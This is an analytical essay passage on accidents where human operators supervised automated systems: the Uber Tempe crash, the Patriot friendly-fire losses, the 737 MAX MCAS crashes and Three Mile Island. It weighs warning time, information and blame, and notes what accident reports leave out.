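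The road was much easier to see than the car's video suggests. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look unavoidable. But a police officer who later drove the same car there at night, at 5 mph, could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. At 45 mph the car would cover that distance in almost ten seconds. The officer knew what to look for, but even half that time would have been enough to brake.

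The software did poorly for a different reason. Each time it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. This was a reasonable concern, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. But the NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to braking.

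When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would therefore have stopped the car just in time or reduced the impact to a low speed. But Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³), so maximum braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. These limits mattered more than the pause, because within them, braking without the pause would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph.

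An alert at the start of the pause would also have come too late. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had warned the same operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later, close to the average in takeover experiments. To give her three seconds and still leave time to brake, the car would have needed to sound the alarm more than four seconds before impact, when its software still predicted no collision. An alarm that early would have had to sound for every object beside the car's path, and such frequent alarms would soon have become useless.

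The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death without any human response. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic.

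The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed its video of the operators. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

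### Two Patriot losses in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (a consent rule), and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a veto rule).

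The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

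The battery's crew could learn very little in that minute. The aircraft's identification system had a fault the pilots didn't know about, probably in its power supply. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

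The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would probably have saved the aircraft. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile has good reason not to wait, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry's recommendations therefore focused on identification and coordination. With a working link to headquarters, the crew could have used the same minute to find out whose aircraft it was.

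It is unclear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado was working under a consent rule or a veto rule. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little, since in Hawley's view an inadequately trained crew will accept whatever the system recommends, which makes the system in effect fully automated.

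After the Tornado loss, commanders tried to add a human check. Batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

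Because of the new check, an order that had been preparatory now gave consent to fire. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. More time would have helped only if he had used it to check the mode, while a display with the words "this order will fire a missile" might have alerted him immediately.

US Central Command's official explanation put more weight on misidentification. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). This is compatible with Hawley's account, because an officer who believed a missile was coming had a reason to ready the launchers. The agreement between three crews may also have looked like confirmation, but it was weak evidence if the same interference misled them all.

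The Air Force then required Patriot units to get authorisation for each engagement. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much protection the coalition had given up.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator control and better identification equipment and communications.

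### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both began when a faulty sensor misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and wrongly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Each full movement took a little over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. They could also cut power to the stabiliser's motor and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives roughly this sequence:

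| Time since MCAS first acted | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the nose down for 9 s |
| 20 s | MCAS acts again after the captain partly corrects the first movement |
| 35 s | The first officer calls for the motor's power to be cut, and the captain agrees |
| 1 min 50 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it isn't working |
| 3 min 10 s | The pilots briefly use the electric switches again |
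| 3 min 20 s | MCAS pushes the nose down once more |
| 3 min 45 s | The recording ends |

The crew chose the prescribed override within about half a minute. By then the stabiliser was far out of position. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the stabiliser made the wheel extremely hard to turn.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed a much faster response, of four seconds, although one of the company's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS completes less than half of its movement in four seconds and all of it within ten.

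American investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure behind it. On the accident flights, that failure also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings, so the pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered. The Lion Air crew's manuals didn't mention MCAS. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control.

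Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, and poor maintenance. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at high power. A crew that reduced power early would have had a better chance, but a design shouldn't depend on that when several alarms go off at once.

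### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic system that had responded correctly. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

| Time since the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
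| 3 s | The relief valve opens |
| 8 s | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 s | The valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 min | Emergency pumps start injecting water automatically |
| 4 min 30 s | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other |
| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |

A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open, but when it went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The reactor was losing water, while steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. A gauge showed that the water level in the tank was high and rising. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they reduced the flow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had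 no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Instead, part of the core melted. The commission also criticised the operators' training, the control room and the industry's failure to pass on a warning. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve also stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency water, but they found the fault in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power.

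After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar plants not to override the system and stop the injection until set conditions showed that it was safe. One condition was that the cooling water had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point.

### More time, better information or a later override

A longer warning would have helped most in the two MAX crashes, where the danger grew with every second that the MCAS software moved the stabilizer. Boeing later gave pilots more time by changing the software instead of asking them to react faster. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

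In Tempe, the operator had enough time to intervene but wasn't watching the road. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the software had identified the hazard, so a second layer of automatic braking was the more dependable remedy.

The Patriot crews mainly needed better information. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know whose aircraft it was, and the officer in the F/A-18 case needed to know what his order would do. The wrong answer about a school bus in Austin was a similar failure, because an agent who took longer but held the same mistaken belief would still have sent the car past the children.

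At Three Mile Island, the operators reduced the flow of emergency water about two and a half minutes after it began. Acting sooner would have done more harm, because each minute of delay would have kept more water in the reactor. The operators then had more than two hours to correct the mistake, but nothing on the panel clearly showed that they had made one.

### Whether the human was at fault

The case against the operator is strongest in the Tempe crash. She was streaming a show, which broke the rules of her job, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The NTSB also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If that is right, replacing her with another lone operator would have left much of the risk. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a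 long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

An accident can have several necessary causes. Either an attentive operator or a working emergency brake would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. Naming the operator first doesn't show which change would prevent more future deaths. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, although readers often think a "probable cause" does.

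The official findings give little reason to blame the crew that shot down the Tornado. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the board knew that the target was a friendly jet, while the officer had only seconds to doubt a track that his equipment had classified as a missile. Hawley isn't a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents proved him right. But the Army's own tests support him. Hawley reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT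 on Patriot* (2007) that the system had misclassified aircraft in a series of trials, and that this information never properly reached the crews' training. The Army board also criticised that training for relying on rote drills.

McCarthy (2013) argues in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that many accident analyses stop once they find an operator to blame, because it is hard to trace what led to the operator's decision. The reports on these accidents mostly avoid that mistake, since all of them also examine equipment, training or management, and their recommendations follow from those findings. "Human error" fairly describes what happened four and a half minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, but it doesn't explain why trained operators at two different plants made the same error.

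### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study overrides that failed. If supervisors prevent 990 of 1,000 potential accidents, investigators write ten reports. They would also write ten if there had been only ten potential accidents and supervisors had prevented none. The reports therefore can't show how often human intervention works or how much time it adds to an ordinary task.

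Even when every failure is counted, the failure rate varies greatly with the denominator. In 2003, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The first rate shows how far to trust Patriot once it fires, and the second shows a pilot's risk on one flight. Neither includes the occasions when a crew correctly held fire, and Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War.

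Successful overrides are sometimes documented only by chance. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off power to the stabiliser's motor and continued safely to Jakarta, but their log entry omitted important details, including their use of the switch. Investigators reconstructed the flight only because the aircraft crashed on its next one.

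A good override can also be counted as a failure. In one of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the car's lane, and the operator took control to avoid it and steered into a parked car. Uber's records list this as a crash, though the operator may well have prevented a head-on collision.
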